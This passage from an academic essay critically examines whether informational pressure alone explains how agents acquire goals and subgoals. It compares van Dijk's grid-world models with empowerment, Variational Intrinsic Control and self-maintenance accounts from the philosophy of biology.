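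A harsher test of whether informational pressure alone produces goals is to make every outcome equally good. The factor exp(βU) in the policy formula is then the same for every action and cancels with the normalising factor Z, leaving π(a|s,g) = p(a|s). Any policy that ignores the goal satisfies this equation. An agent that always goes north, one that walks in circles and one that moves at random all use 0 bits of goal information, so the pressure does not select among them.

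Van Dijk ran into a similar problem when he first gave an agent a memory. The agent's utility did not depend on what it remembered, so minimising information one step at a time led it to choose its memory states at random, which made the memory useless. The agent began to use its memory only when he also counted the information that memory would save later. Even a structure that exists to save information therefore needs some benefit to offset the information it uses at first.

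### Taking away the irregularities of the world

A world can also be too uniform to have informational subgoals. For example, an agent might move in the four compass directions on a 7 by 7 grid whose opposite edges join up, so that leaving on the east side brings it back on the west. Wherever the agent is, the other 48 squares are equally likely to be its goal. Only one move is good for the 12 squares in the agent's row or column, while two moves are equally good for the other 36.

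The agent uses the least goal information by choosing evenly between good moves. Its average policy then gives each move a probability of 1/4, and on every square it needs

(12 × 2 + 36 × 1) / 48 = 1.25 bits

Always preferring east–west moves when there is a choice would raise this to 1.54 bits. No move suits more goals than any other, so the agent saves nothing by forming a habit. An agent under informational pressure therefore behaves exactly like one that breaks ties at random, and has no preferred paths. If journeys are equally likely to start anywhere, the amount of new goal information is also the same on every square, so no subgoal stands out.

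Van Dijk made three squares costly to enter in his wrap-around grid, partly to prevent trivial solutions caused by symmetry. One such square is enough to make other squares differ. On the square just west of it, the agent never has a good reason to step east, and the information it needs about the goal falls to 1.16 bits if the 47 remaining squares are equally likely goals. An uneven goal distribution would also break the symmetry. Informational pressure can be enough to produce subgoals only if the goals or the world already make some places different from others.

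### What a contributing cause can explain

A defender of van Dijk can accept all of this, because a cause can explain something without being the only cause. A spark may be a good explanation for a barn fire even though the barn would not have burned without the hay inside it.

Van Dijk accepts that other pressures could lead to similar structures. For example, an agent might develop a memory because its senses provide too little information. But his own agents gained no reward for the structures they developed. He suggests that an animal could acquire such a structure because it saves information, and only later find other uses for it. Evolution would then not need to produce a new ability and its use at the same time.

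This explanation is worthwhile and does not require pressure to create the goals, but it must identify something that would have been different without the pressure. The preferred paths and the subgoal on the open floor meet this requirement, but the junction in the T-shaped maze does not.

### How an agent could acquire more goals

Van Dijk's model of sensor evolution gives a partial account of how an agent comes to have many goals. The agent starts with a sensor built for one task, takes on whichever other task it can perform best with that sensor, adds any detail the sensor lacks for the new task, and repeats. In a typical run with 46 tasks, the sensor was good enough for near-optimal performance on all of them after the agent had adapted to seven. After the agent had adapted to seven more tasks, the sensor allowed perfect performance.

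An agent can therefore acquire a wide range of goals while under pressure to save information. But the new tasks became feasible because of information the pressure had not removed. The sensors carried two to three times as much information as the agent's actions used. When van Dijk restricted an agent to the information in its actions for the original task, it performed much worse on many of the others. He also supplied the 46 tasks himself, so the model explains the order in which an agent might adopt them but not where they come from.

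### Keeping options open without a stated goal

Empowerment is a measure that can guide behaviour without a stated goal. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define it as the most information that an agent could send from its next n actions to its own later sensor reading:

max over p(a₀,…,aₙ₋₁) of I(A₀,…,Aₙ₋₁; Sₙ)

If the agent can see the whole state and its actions have predictable effects, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states it could be in after n steps. Van Dijk and colleagues compare empowerment with their own measure. Empowerment leads an agent without a task to keep its options open, whereas saving goal information leads an agent that already has a goal to do the same.

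Klyubin and colleagues tested empowerment on a cart with a pole hinged to its top. The agent always pushed the cart in the direction that led to higher empowerment over the next ten actions. This was enough to balance the pole, although nobody had given the agent that task.

In the T-shaped maze, empowerment can pick out the junction without information about goals. With a horizon of one step, the junction scores 2 bits and the squares next to it score 1.58. But at three steps the junction ties with the square below it, and at five steps every square scores 3 bits, because the agent can reach every square from any starting square. Klyubin and colleagues describe the horizon as the main free variable in their model. A modeller also has to specify the agent's sensors and actions, and how finely to divide their values.

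The list of available actions can determine whether a doorway between two large rooms scores higher than the open floor. With only the four compass moves, an agent starting in the doorway could be on any of 19 squares after three steps, compared with 16 for an agent on the open floor. The doorway scores higher only because the agent can use up a step by bumping into the frame. If the modeller adds an action for staying still, the open floor scores higher, with 25 squares against 19.

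Empowerment does not remove the need for a goal distribution. Computing it involves maximising over the probabilities of action sequences, which in a predictable world makes every reachable state equally likely. This again assumes equal odds, now over the states the agent can reach within the horizon, and those odds need not match what the agent will actually want. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an agent whose goal is to let a pole fall to the right. They argue that balancing the pole is still good preparation, because the agent can easily let an upright pole fall but cannot easily raise a fallen one. That is sensible advice when the agent's next goal is unknown, but it does not predict how often each goal will arise.

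*Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) uses empowerment to learn goals. Earlier work on representing control over many goals assumed that the goals were given, whereas this paper describes a way to learn options that reliably lead to as many different states as possible. Modhe and colleagues add informational pressure to this method through a penalty on information, which works against maximising empowerment. At a penalty weight of 0.1, empowerment stayed at zero. A weight of 0.01 was best for later tasks, and performance declined at lower weights. Moderate pressure therefore helped to identify useful subgoals, but the variety of states reached came from maximising empowerment.

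### Goals from self-maintenance

Philosophers of biology offer a different source of goals. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama start from a living thing's need to keep itself going. A heart is supposed to pump blood because the whole body, including the heart itself, depends on it. They argue that behaviour is organised similarly, with habits that support one another and together make up an agent's identity. In their account, maintaining this network is the highest goal, and more specific goals are means to it.

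Barandiaran and Rama do not count every state that a system tends towards as a goal. If they did, no agent could ever fail, because wherever it ended up would be its goal, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die. They require a goal to shape the whole course of an action:

- The agent begins the action because of the goal.
- It can correct for disturbances along the way, or switch to another method if something blocks it.
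- If it succeeds, it moves on to something else. If it fails, it tries again in a way that takes account of the failure, or gives up and turns to another goal that fits with its wider aims.

The agents in van Dijk's grids meet only some of these conditions. Their policy covers every square, so they can recover if pushed off course. But nothing else about the agents depends on whether they reach the goal, and they have no wider aims to return to if they fail. By Barandiaran and Rama's standard, the goals belong to the modeller. Adding a penalty on information would not change this, because the agents would still lose nothing of their own by failing.

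Van Dijk and colleagues' account also separates two meanings of "subgoal". In one of their examples, someone at a party wants ginger ale in a particular glass, and so has to find both the drink and the glass. These are subgoals in the ordinary sense of means to an end. But if the person has wanted nothing else all evening, there is no uncertainty about the goal, so neither would be an informational subgoal. Removing the variety of goals therefore eliminates subgoals in their sense, but not the steps that any agent must complete to get what it wants.

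In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's approach, survival is a single goal and gives no goal information. Self-maintenance partly fills this gap. Barandiaran and Rama divide the highest goal into more specific ones. They do not assign these probabilities, but they suggest what the probabilities might depend on. For instance, how much someone needs to drink over the next few hours depends on the temperature and how much they have already drunk. If a researcher estimated the probabilities from an animal's behaviour, the calculation would still need a goal distribution, but that distribution would be a fact about the animal.

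The modeller would also have to decide what counts as part of the animal's state and what counts as its goal. Van Dijk observes that when he walks into a kitchen, whether he should make tea or a sandwich depends on whether he is thirsty or hungry. He needs goal information in the kitchen if thirst and hunger count as goals, but not if they count as part of his bodily state and that state settles what he will do.
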